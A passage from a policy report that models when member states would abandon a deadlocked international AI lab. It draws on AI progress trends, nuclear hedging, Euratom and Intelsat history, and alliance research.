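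| 7 | 32.4% | 3.2% | 1.9 | 2 |

The member leaves at the end of month 7, even though *S*, *L* and *c* haven't changed since the first day and no one has made a new threat or demand. The other members may look for an event that made it leave and find none. The member needs to look only one month ahead, because *h* can only fall while the silence lasts. If waiting one more month isn't worthwhile, waiting longer won't be either.

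A member that follows this rule will sometimes leave too early. About 74% of these deadlocks last the full seven months, and roughly a third of those would have settled after another ten months on average. The departing member can't know whether its deadlock is one of them, so its decision can be reasonable and still destroy a lab that would have recovered.

The departure date is also very sensitive to the assumed numbers. If waiting costs 1 a month instead of 2, the member stays for 16 months. If it costs 3, waiting only breaks even in the first month and loses money after that. A more optimistic member, initially 70% sure that the dispute can be settled, waits 15 months. Two members with identical interests might leave eight months apart because one trusted the negotiators more. These exact dates are a little misleading, though, because waiting gains the original member very little. Following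 the rule is worth 43.4 on average, against 40 for leaving on the first day.

### Summits, concessions and other complications

A failed summit of heads of government is much stronger evidence about a dispute than a quiet August. If half of all disputes that can be settled would have been settled at such a summit, its failure immediately halves the odds that this one can be settled, from 1:1 to 1:2. Six or seven quiet months would lower the odds by the same amount. This brings the member in the example exactly to the point where waiting is no longer worthwhile. Deadlines like those in FCAS are therefore risky, because although they may force a compromise, a missed one gives every member strong evidence that no compromise is coming.

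The most serious simplification is that the member can't give in. Suppose it could end the deadlock today by accepting its opponent's terms, and its share in the lab would still be worth 90. Giving in would then be far better than leaving for 40. The member might hold out for a while, as in Fearon's model, but it should eventually concede and stay.

The rule fits two other situations better. In the first, two members are quarrelling and a third has no concession to offer that would end the deadlock. In the second, a member would rather leave than accept its opponent's terms, as might be true of a state that has been outvoted on who may use the finished models. A bystander may therefore leave before the members with the strongest views on the dispute.

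The rule also ignores the member's own effect on the deadlock, since its preparations to leave could make the other members more or less willing to compromise. It leaves out how they would respond to a departure, and it measures money, security and prestige on a single scale. Governments also don't review their membership every month. They are more likely to do so when a budget is due or after an election, so real departures probably cluster around those dates.

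*S*, *L* and *c* also change over time. *L* depends on what the member holds in reserve and what it would lose by leaving, and *S* depends on what developers outside the lab are doing. Treating these values as constant for seven months is reasonable for a fighter jet due in 2040, but less so for AI, where they can change a lot in that time.

### What a stalled lab loses in a year

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* estimated that this horizon was doubling about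 every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the horizon doubles more than three times a year, growing about tenfold. A lab that stopped training when the best models could do one day's work would start again a year later when they could do two weeks' work. Even during the seven-month wait in the example, the horizon would grow almost fourfold. In March 2025, METR had estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown only 3.3-fold during a one-year stall.

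The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which puts growth over a twelve-month stall somewhere between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons are much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

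Long tasks are also a weak point because METR (2026), in an earlier version of the test, had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. A tenfold rise also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

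A larger worry is that the tasks don't resemble the work governments want AI to do. Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

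In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a stalled lab would fall behind more slowly in everyday usefulness than in benchmark results. A government that wanted help with office work could then wait longer before leaving than one that wanted to automate software development or AI research.

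The trend could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating the company's research. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the 3.6-month doubling time halved, a one-year stall would span a hundredfold rise.

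### How quickly copying gets cheaper

The longer a joint lab stays deadlocked, the less compute a departing member needs to match the lab's frozen model, because better algorithms and data reduce the training compute required to reach the same capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction per year. At that rate, a member that leaves after seven months of deadlock needs about a quarter of the compute that the model would have required at the start, and one that leaves after twelve months needs a tenth.

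This figure is far less certain than METR's doubling time. Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from a twofold to a fiftyfold fall per year, so after a year of deadlock the departing member might need half the original compute or only 2%. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track progress on them for long. The available estimates also leave out most improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a higher rate by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. But the 60× figure depends on subjective weights, and the median across the levels is only 16×.

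Small states may see less of this saving than large ones. Epoch AI notes that some innovations help much more in large training runs. In one experiment, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A member that leaves a joint lab for a modest national data centre would be moving to smaller runs, where such innovations help less.

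The cost of running a finished model is falling too, and researchers have measured this more closely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It falls 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gave an earlier, rougher estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

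These figures matter most to a member that would be content to use AI without building it. They probably overstate how much the cost of running models has fallen for real work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. They also don't directly measure the cost of training a model.

A departing member might not have to train a copy at all. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models. If that gap persists and a lab at the frontier stops improving its models, free ones would match them before the member in the example lost patience. After a long deadlock, the weights a departing member could take with it would then be worth little, though a government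 might still prefer them to a downloaded model from a country it distrusts.

Catching up with a frozen lab is much easier than catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how developers with little compute can follow those with more by reproducing published or leaked methods and by training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, which may cut the compute they need several-fold. Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for having a tenth of the compute, partly because the leaders can also copy the followers. Even a developer that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leaders kept advancing.

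### How the speed of AI changes the wait

A frozen lab loses value each month, so a later settlement adds less and members leave sooner. The effect of cheaper copying is harder to predict. If copying is already cheap when the deadlock begins, *L* is high from the start and the member leaves early. But if copying gets cheaper every month, the member also gains by delaying its departure.

If *L* rises by 1 a month in the example and everything else stays the same, waiting gains the member that extra point even if the deadlock continues. The net loss from waiting a month then falls from 2 to about 1, and the member leaves after 13 silent months instead of seven. In reality, *L* may not rise, because the frontier is moving too. Matching last year's best model for a tenth of the price gains the member little if that model has lost most of its value.

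The lab benefits from the same savings. If its members settle after a year, they can rebuild their old model for a fraction of what it cost and spend the rest of the budget on a better one. They can't so easily recover the year of experience that other developers gained. A stall is therefore less damaging than the tenfold rise in time horizons suggests, as long as the lab keeps its staff and data centres.

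Fast progress also puts pressure on the opponent. Fearon predicts fewer long standoffs when each day without agreement does a lot of harm compared with what is in dispute, and this applies to everyone in the deadlock. Suppose the speed of AI doubles the loss from waiting in the example from 2 to 4, but also doubles the monthly chance of settling a dispute that can be settled, from 10% to 20%. The member now leaves after four silent months instead of seven. The chance of a settlement before then is about 30%, slightly higher than the original 26%. If the loss doubles but the others are no readier to compromise, the member should leave at once.

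## National programs kept in reserve

France could return to a fighter of its own within days because Dassault had never lost the ability to build one, while Germany had to look for new partners. Members of a joint AI lab would also differ in their ability to proceed alone, long before any deadlock began. A member's hedging program, the national capacity it keeps or builds in case the lab fails, strongly affects *L*, the value of leaving, in the rule for how long to wait.

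### What a reserve contains

To train a frontier model by itself, a state needs chips, the power to run them, data, and people who have managed large training runs. It will usually also want a domestic company to employ those people and sell the model. The estimates below of how quickly each of these could support a frontier effort are rough.

| Part of the reserve | Time needed | Main obstacle |
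|---|---|---|
| Chips already running | Days or weeks | Other users have contracts for them |
| A new data centre | Several months to several years | Power, grid connections and chip deliveries |
| Staff on loan to the lab | Weeks | Some will not want to come home |
| A new team | A year or more | Few people have the experience |
| Data | Months | Copyright, and the price of expert work |
| A company that already trains models | Almost none | It has its own customers and investors |
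| Know-how copied from the lab | Almost none | It ages quickly |

Construction can be very fast. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it used an existing factory and brought in gas turbines for power. A ministry bound by procurement law would probably need much longer. A training run needs chips, staff and electricity at the same time, so it can't start until the last of these is ready.

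A company that already trains models is the most useful part of a reserve program, because it keeps a team in practice and its customers cover some of the costs. It also makes a state's intentions harder to judge. The French government benefits from Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own large models, whether or not France plans to leave EFAI.

Researchers who return from a joint lab bring a copy of the weights. They also know which of the lab's expensive experiments failed, so a national team can avoid repeating them.

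### How states hedge with nuclear technology

The best-developed theory of such reserves concerns nuclear weapons. In the 1960s many people expected dozens of states to acquire the bomb. Levite explained in *Never Say Never Again* why this did not happen, partly by pointing to states that kept the option open without building weapons. He called this nuclear hedging and warned that some of these states might one day resume weapons work.

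*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) distinguishes hedging from two conditions often confused with it. A state has *latency* if its peaceful or other military programs have given it technology useful for a nuclear weapon, without any plan to build one. It *hedges* if it deliberately develops the capabilities to build one but holds off doing so for now. A *threshold* state has taken hedging furthest and could have a bomb within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one.

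The same deadline would be very hard to meet in AI. If the training run alone takes three months, a state could have a frontier model within six only if it already had the chips, power and team. Most governments that talk about sovereign AI are closer to latency, since they bought their supercomputers for science and supported their startups to help the economy.

*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022) summarizes the political scientist Vipin Narang's three kinds of hedging. A state that faces no acute threat practises technical hedging, keeping the technology without saying what would make it build a weapon. A state that faces a threat but has a great power's formal protection practises insurance hedging, making clear that it will build weapons if the protection fails. A state that faces a threat without such protection practises hard hedging when its politicians have not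 agreed to build the bomb.

Japan is Narang's main example of an insurance hedger. Whenever its security has worsened, its leaders have hinted in public that it might build nuclear weapons, and the United States has responded by reaffirming its promise to protect Japan. In a joint AI lab, the equivalent promise would be guaranteed access to the lab's models. Insurance hedgers might be fairly easy partners, because the other members would know which promise they had to keep.

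States that hide their programs are more dangerous, and Narang expects most future proliferators to hide theirs because other states could stop any program they discovered. An exclusive lab that punished national programs would give its members the same motive to hide. But Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons, so his types are of little help in understanding states that have the technology but have never considered using it. Many states may be in that position with AI.

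A national program kept in reserve can also be useful to a state that never leaves the joint lab. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) examines states that used the prospect of a bomb to get concessions from the United States. During the Cold War, Italy and Japan threatened to keep their civil nuclear programs unrestricted, Italy to get more military assistance and Japan to get Okinawa back.

Such a state has to convince others both that it will go ahead if refused and that it will stop if given concessions. Its threat sounds like a bluff if it has too little technology, and its promise to stop becomes hard to believe if it has too much. Volpe described this relationship to the NPS Foundation as an upside-down U, with the most leverage in the middle. In his cases, this "sweet spot" consistently coincided with the ability to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb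 needs.

In AI, the middle would probably be a large working data centre with a team able to use it. A member without one can't credibly threaten to train its own model, while a member whose company is about to finish a frontier model can't easily promise to stop. The promise is harder to make than in the nuclear case because chips that serve a country's banks and hospitals can also train a rival model. The threat may also fail because the members of a non-exclusive AI lab may not care very much if a small partner leaves, whereas the United States wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons almost everywhere.

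Most states that kept a nuclear capability in reserve never acquired a weapon. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts 32 states that have been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Ten of them acquired nuclear weapons, 17 had a weapons program but stopped before acquiring any, and five never had a program. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked for decades to limit the number of nuclear states, whereas no treaty forbids a national AI model and many voters would like to have one.

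Outsiders have also often mistaken nuclear programs kept in reserve for efforts to build weapons. According to Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, alarmist intelligence estimates claimed that states with little or no desire for nuclear weapons intended to build them. Members of a joint AI lab could similarly misread a partner's new data centre.

### How partners learn from a shared project

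A nuclear hedger usually has to build or buy its reserve, but a member of a joint lab can build part of its reserve inside the lab. Management researchers have studied a similar problem in learning alliances, in which companies cooperate mainly to learn from one another. Khanna's *The Scope of Alliances* (1998) divides the companies' gains into common benefits, which are shared by all participants, and private benefits, which go to only some. If two carmakers develop an engine together, the engine is a common benefit, while any welding methods that one learns from the other and uses in its own factories are a private benefit.

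*The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) argues that competition between partners is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large compared with its common ones. A firm that has learned enough can collect private benefits even after the alliance ends, but it gets common benefits only while the partners keep working together. A firm that cares mostly about private benefits should therefore learn quickly and leave, and its partners, expecting this, should hurry too. The balance depends on relative scope, roughly the share of a firm's business that the alliance covers, because a firm with no other business has nowhere else to use what it learns.

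Luxembourg has few places outside EFAI to use new skills in training models, whereas France has Mistral. If the theory holds for states, the members that get the most private benefit from a joint lab are also best able to leave it. EFAI's commitment to open science should reduce the problem, because everyone can read published results. But the staff's unpublished experience still benefits whoever hires them next.

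*Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* (Kapmeier, 2005) describes private benefits as a kind of hidden agenda. In EFAI these benefits are partly public, since the Élysée press release lists new European startups among the lab's goals, and each startup will have to be based in a particular country.

Inkpen's *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) criticizes the theory for relying on simple economic models, which leaves it somewhat disconnected from how people manage alliances between companies. The theory fits states even less well because they don't own what their researchers know. A Polish engineer who learns to manage large training runs at EFAI may take that knowledge to California instead of Warsaw.

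A deadlock that stops the lab from training models also stops its staff from gaining experience in training them. A member that stayed mostly for that experience then loses its main reason to wait for the deadlock to end.

### What a reserve does to the wait

In the earlier example, leaving was worth 40 to the member and a share in a working lab was worth 100, and the member left after seven months without a settlement. If a strong national program raises the value of leaving to 70, a settlement adds only 30. At the initial 5% chance of a settlement, the expected gain from staying another month is 1.5. This is less than the 2 the member loses by staying that month, so it leaves at once.

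But if the program is unfinished and its value will rise from 70 to 71 by next month, waiting brings the same 1.5 plus about 0.95, because there is a 95% chance that the deadlock continues and the member can still use the extra point. The total of 2.45 is more than the member loses by waiting. The member stays for four silent months if the program keeps growing by 1 a month, but leaves after two if the growth stops then.

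A hedging program can therefore delay a member's departure from the joint lab while the program is being built and hasten it afterwards. This may confuse the other members, because a partner that has attended every meeting and seemed patient may resign as soon as its own data centre opens.

Waiting for the national program to grow before leaving the lab makes sense only if the program grows faster while the member stays. The member may still be learning from its partners, or it may need the lab's existing models until its own are ready. It may also fear that chip suppliers would treat it worse once it left.

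A reserve also reduces the harm from waiting, since the member has other models to use during the deadlock. If the program raises the value of leaving from 40 to 70 and cuts the monthly loss during the deadlock from 2 to 1, the member waits seven months, as long as it would with no reserve. But the reserve may still change the outcome of the dispute. In Fearon's model, the side that loses less from a deadlock holds out longer, so a member with a reserve is more likely to get its way.

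### The case for letting members keep one

The strongest member of a joint lab can promise the others fair treatment, but once they have sent their researchers away and sold their chips, they can do little if it breaks the promise. If they can still leave, the strongest member risks losing them by breaking its promise, so they have more reason to believe it. Weaker states may therefore refuse to join unless they can keep some national capacity.

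American allies learned in June 2026 how quickly they could lose access to American AI models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its Mythos model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also kept OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions, but allies could not be sure it would do so next time.

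As a reserve, Winter-Levy and colleagues most strongly recommend leverage over some part of the supply chain that others cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the United States a reason not to cut the Netherlands off, though it does not give the Netherlands a model of its own. Such leverage also alarms partners less than a secret training run would.

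In a note for Forethought, MacAskill treats national capacity as bargaining power even before a joint project exists. He suggests that allies could push the United States to join one with an "Airbus for AGI", a rival program named after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. They could also buy as many chips as possible and announce that they would use them only in an international project. MacAskill thinks such threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for fairly little and the United States would still control most decisions.

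He mentions some ugly threats that the allies might make, such as cutting corners and racing faster, or selling model weights to China. A reserve protects its owner by making a race possible, so a lab that wants both fairness and safety would have to decide how large a reserve to permit.

Whitlark and Mehta note that West Germany used its reserve nuclear program to win good terms from the United States in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. They also find that the United States tends to cooperate more with states that are open about their nuclear technology. Openness probably helps in AI too, though a member that shows its partners a large data centre gives them a reason to build their own.

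### Euratom and its members' reactors

National programs can take over the work of a joint project even if no member leaves it. In 1958 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom to develop nuclear energy together. Under its treaty, ministers had to approve the research program unanimously and for no more than five years at a time, so every member had a chance to block it at least once every five years.

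France already had a large atomic energy commission, which spent several times as much as Euratom and tested a bomb in 1960. French engineers favored reactors that ran on natural uranium, which France could fuel without American help. German companies preferred American designs that used enriched uranium. Researchers at Euratom's center in Ispra, Italy, worked on a third type, ORGEL, which was cooled by an organic liquid, but no member ordered a power station based on it.

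Euratom's second five-year research program ended in 1967, and the member states could not agree on another. Research continued on annual budgets, with side programs that only some members paid for. France and Germany meanwhile kept developing reactors at home.

The national programs kept in reserve helped cause Euratom's deadlock. Each large member had engineers and companies that stood to lose if Euratom chose another country's reactor. A rule against starting new national programs would not have prevented the conflict, because the French program was older than Euratom. A joint AI lab could have the same trouble if members wanted it to use their own companies' models or chips.

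Euratom still exists, and no member formally left it until Britain, which had joined in 1973, withdrew with Brexit in 2020. But where the national programs of the 1960s replaced common work, they were a form of defection.

### Symphonie and Ariane

European governments had almost no communications satellite capability to fall back on when the United States was setting up Intelsat. They considered threatening to build a rival system. According to Forethought, they realized that their technology was not good enough and negotiated for the best deal they could get. The interim agreement of 1964 did not allow regional systems, but it provided for a new negotiation later, when everyone expected the Europeans to be stronger.

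In 1967 France and Germany agreed to build Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite. They planned to launch it on the joint European rocket Europa, but Europa failed again in November 1971 and the governments funding it soon withdrew their support. France and Germany then had to ask the United States to launch Symphonie. The United States agreed only for experimental use, because a commercial service could compete with Intelsat. An American rocket launched the first of two Symphonie satellites in December 1974.

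The American condition gave supporters of a European rocket a strong argument. In July 1973 European governments approved the program that became Ariane, which first flew in December 1979. The condition was not the only reason, since France had launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1965 and wanted independence in space anyway. But the Americans had meant to protect the joint system by restricting what its members could do outside it, and the restriction helped persuade those members that they needed an outside option.

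France and Germany stayed in Intelsat anyway. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote share at 40%, took management away from the American company COMSAT and included a procedure for approving separate systems. European capacity probably helped secure these better terms, although Ariane was still years from flying. The effect of that capacity is hard to separate from that of the promise of renegotiation the Europeans had obtained in 1964.

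### Whether most members could restart

A serious objection to the whole argument is that most states have no frontier program to go back to. The Élysée press release on EFAI states that no European country or company can assemble the necessary computing power, capital, data and talent alone. The founders of a joint lab have an interest in stressing this, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that no middle power can individually match American or Chinese AI.

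Published figures on chips mostly support them. MacAskill's draft treaty would require permission for training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and that size is a useful yardstick. The times below assume that every chip works only on the training run, at 40% of its theoretical speed. They also assume Nvidia's 2024 generation of chips for the last two rows and the previous generation for the rest.

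| Computing power | Chips | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 | About 5,400 | 15 years |
| The hours pledged to EFAI | Equivalent to 11,400 | 7 years |
| Germany's JUPITER, opened in 2025 | About 24,000 | Over 3 years |
| One EU "gigafactory" as first planned | About 100,000 | 4 months |
| Nvidia's planned deliveries to South Korea | Over 260,000 | 7 weeks |

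Germany hosts JUPITER, a supercomputer with about twice as many chips as seven states plan to lend EFAI. The EU paid for half of it, and scientists use it for other work. Germany also could not train a frontier model on it in any reasonable time. The gigafactories would change this, but the EU opened its call for seven of them only in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). A country that hosted one would have a large reserve on its territory, but might not have the right to use it alone.

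South Korea looks strongest on paper among the middle powers. Nvidia announced chip deliveries to the country in October 2025, and Korean companies such as Naver train their own models. But the chips are to be split between the government and four corporate groups and will arrive over several years, so no one could start a seven-week training run on all of them now.

Companies and staff are spread as unevenly as chips. France has Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch company ASML. The total is more than EFAI's starting budget, but the Dutch investment may limit how far Mistral could serve a purely French program. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind, one of the strongest AI teams in the world, but DeepMind's owner is American. The United States has several frontier companies, so it would already have a full program running if it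 left a joint lab.

The objection therefore holds for most of the likely members if they try to return to the frontier alone, but it is weaker if several leave together. France and Germany together have a company, a large supercomputer and much bigger budgets than EFAI, and European industry is already organizing across borders. On 3 December 2026, Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight major companies would work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

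A member may also prefer its own program even if that program is behind the frontier, because the alternative is a joint lab that has stopped. In EFAI, a return to national programs would more likely resemble Euratom than a race, with the larger members sending their best people and new chips to national companies.

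## How competitors outside the lab change the choice

Companies and governments outside the joint lab would keep training models throughout a deadlock, and some of them might offer a deal to a member deciding whether to leave. So far, this report has compared the joint lab only with the member's own program.

### What an outside developer does to the decision rule

An outside developer that keeps advancing lowers *S*, the value of a share in a working lab. A lab that restarts a year late has fewer customers, and its members have less influence over how the rest of the world uses AI. The same progress makes a national program less valuable, because one state would have fewer chips with which to compete against the same developers. But *L*, the value of leaving, depends on the member's best alternative, so it can rise if the outside developer will sell its models to the member or belongs to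 a coalition that the member could join.

The member's choice depends on the gap between *S* and *L*. In the earlier example, the deadlock had a 5% chance of ending in the first month and waiting lowered the member's payoff by 2, so the member stayed only if the gap was more than 40.

| What outsiders do | *S* | *L* | Expected gain from waiting a month | The member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 3.0 | Stays |
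| Make the lab less valuable | 75 | 40 | 1.75 | Leaves |
| Make the lab and a national program less valuable | 75 | 15 | 3.0 | Stays |
| Do both, and offer a deal worth 50 | 75 | 50 | 1.25 | Leaves |

A competitor that harms only the lab makes the member leave at once. If the competitor also harms the member's prospects outside the lab by the same amount, the gap returns to 60 and the member waits seven months, as it would with no competitor.

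Outside progress might also reduce every term in the comparison by the same proportion, which leaves the decision unchanged. If *S*, *L* and the monthly loss from waiting all fall by a quarter, the member still waits seven months. If *S* and *L* fall to 75 and 30 but the monthly loss stays the same, the member leaves after three silent months. A fast competitor is therefore not in itself a reason to leave.

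A supplier's offer gives a member less reason to leave the lab if the member can accept it and stay. A member of a non-exclusive lab could buy American models during the deadlock and keep its seat, which would make the wait easier. An offer to join a rival coalition that demanded loyalty would make the wait harder, because the member would have to leave the lab to accept.

### Whether a common rival holds members together

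A strong competitor could unite a lab, because members afraid to face it alone would compromise sooner. *L* would then fall, and the chance of a settlement would rise. A competitor could also make members impatient, because each month of deadlock does more harm when a rival is using it to get ahead. Both effects could occur in the same lab.

Research on groups gives only limited support to the first view. *Conflict and Cohesion* (Stein, 1976) reviewed studies from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science on whether outside conflict makes groups more cohesive. Examples were easy to find, but not all the studies supported the idea, and the effect depended on several other variables. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* (Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu, 2022) found that cooperation held up better when people expected a threat. Unlike the people in these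 groups, governments can often look for another group to join.

Cooperation may also depend on whether the threat is natural or comes from an enemy. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* models a group's defence against a natural threat as the sum of everyone's efforts, so each player is tempted to leave the work to others. Against an enemy, the defence is only as good as the smallest effort, so each player wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs.

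A joint AI lab would have both problems. Members' chips add up, so a member may hope that its partners will buy more. Protection against theft depends more on the smallest effort, because a spy can steal the model weights from the worst-guarded data centre. The threat of a hostile intelligence service might therefore lead members to guard the weights more carefully but not to contribute more money. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) describes another group of models, in which a threat makes each player's contribution more critical. That would apply to a training run that needed every member's chips, but not to one that could easily proceed without those of a small member such as Luxembourg.

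Military alliances are the best large set of cases. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed from 1816 to 1989. In 180 of them, the members broke or renegotiated the agreement before it was due to end. The study measured outside threat by adding up the power of unfriendly neighbors and great powers. The risk of an early end was 62% higher when the threat to either ally had fallen by more than 30% since the alliance began, and 226% higher when either ally formed a new alliance with an outsider.

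Both figures need some caution. The result for threat was statistically significant only at certain cutoffs, and falling threat had no significant effect on the risk that an ally would break the agreement outright. Leeds and Savun consider the 226% probably misleading, because some states look for a new ally when they already want to leave the old one. They also tested what happens when a threat fades, while a stalled AI lab would face a growing one. Their study is stronger evidence that alternatives endanger a partnership than that a stronger rival would save one.

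Alternatives seem to harm cooperation most when partners want different things. According to a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Paul Poast found that alliance negotiations tend to fail when states' war plans are incompatible, especially if the states have attractive alternatives. His main example is the failed Anglo-German talks of 1901.

However, distrust between partners does not necessarily make them weaker against a rival. In the model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019), allies who also fear each other commit more resources to the conflict and leave less of the work to their partners. Distrust might likewise lead members of an AI lab to build more capacity, though much of it could be national capacity they would later use to leave.

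### Why alternatives force some institutions to change

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy compares international institutions to companies in a market. In some policy areas, states can easily pursue their aims elsewhere, so a dissatisfied member can credibly threaten to leave. The institution then has to adapt or lose members. Where the alternatives are poor, an institution can ignore complaints for decades and remain important.

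Japan's campaign for more influence in the 1980s is one of Lipscy's main cases. Japan had the world's second-largest economy and wanted a matching share of the votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It got what it wanted much faster in the World Bank. Many kinds of donors can give development aid, so Japan could have spent its money elsewhere. Managing a financial crisis requires information about many countries, large sums at short notice and political cover for unpopular conditions, and all of these are much harder to assemble outside the IMF.

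The United States used similar threats with mixed results. It got better voting rules in the International Fund for Agricultural Development by threatening to withhold funding, as Lipscy recounts in Stanford News Service's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, refused American demands in 1984, and the United States left for nearly twenty years. Serious reform did not begin until 1999.

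A research group at the Center for Advanced Studies in Munich objected in 2020 that theories like Lipscy's assume challengers always bargain with power. A state can also shame an institution by pointing out that it violates its own principles, and outside options then matter less. A small member of an AI lab might do this if the lab had promised to share its benefits fairly, but shaming seems less promising in a dispute over who gets a data centre.

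In Lipscy's more hopeful outcome, competition leads an institution to adapt, but deadlock makes this harder. Members of a joint AI lab may all see that they are about to lose a partner, but a concession usually needs the same votes they have failed to assemble. Competition can then lead the partner to leave over a dispute that the lab might otherwise have survived. A lab whose staff could change research plans without a vote would have a better chance of adapting.

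Intelsat, MacAskill's model for an AI project, had more than a decade to adapt to serious private competition, whereas a stalled AI lab would have months. Private competition became substantial only in the late 1980s, according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?*. In 1997 the American official Gleason testified that companies expected to launch 76 commercial satellites that year and about 125 the next. A paper from the Clinton White House noted that even Intelsat thought its treaty structure made it too rigid to expand into new markets. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

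### A lab that includes every leading state

If the United States, China and all other leading AI states belonged to one exclusive lab, as in the MAGIC proposal, a deadlock would amount to a moratorium on frontier AI development almost everywhere. No competitor would overtake the lab, so waiting would do its members little harm. People mainly worried about safety might welcome the delay.

But the reward for leaving would also be unusually large, because a member that restarted its own program would be competing with a stalled lab. Each member would have to watch the others for signs of a restart, and they would have no common rival to unite them. States outside the lab might also catch up eventually, since better algorithms would make its frozen models cheaper to reproduce. That would probably take longer than it does now, because much of the research behind those algorithms would have stopped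 too.

A joint AI lab is unlikely to exist soon. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. It adds that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

### An American-led lab facing China

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it, though he would encourage China to join later. Until China joined, his nine founders would face a strong competitor, which some would fear more than others. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, China 15% and the EU 5%.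 An American program outside the lab would still be very strong, while a Canadian one would have little hope of keeping up with the United States or China.

Suppose that a share in the lab is initially worth 100 to both the United States and Canada, while leaving is worth 55 to the United States and 40 to Canada. At the start of a deadlock, both would wait. Rapid Chinese progress then lowers the value of a share to 85 for both countries, and the value of leaving to 50 for the United States and 20 for Canada. Waiting another month now brings the United States an expected 1.75, which is less than the 2 it loses by waiting, but brings Canada 3.25. Chinese progress has therefore given Canada a stronger reason to stay and the United States a reason to leave. The American departure would be the more serious loss, because the lab could hardly survive it but could continue without Canada.

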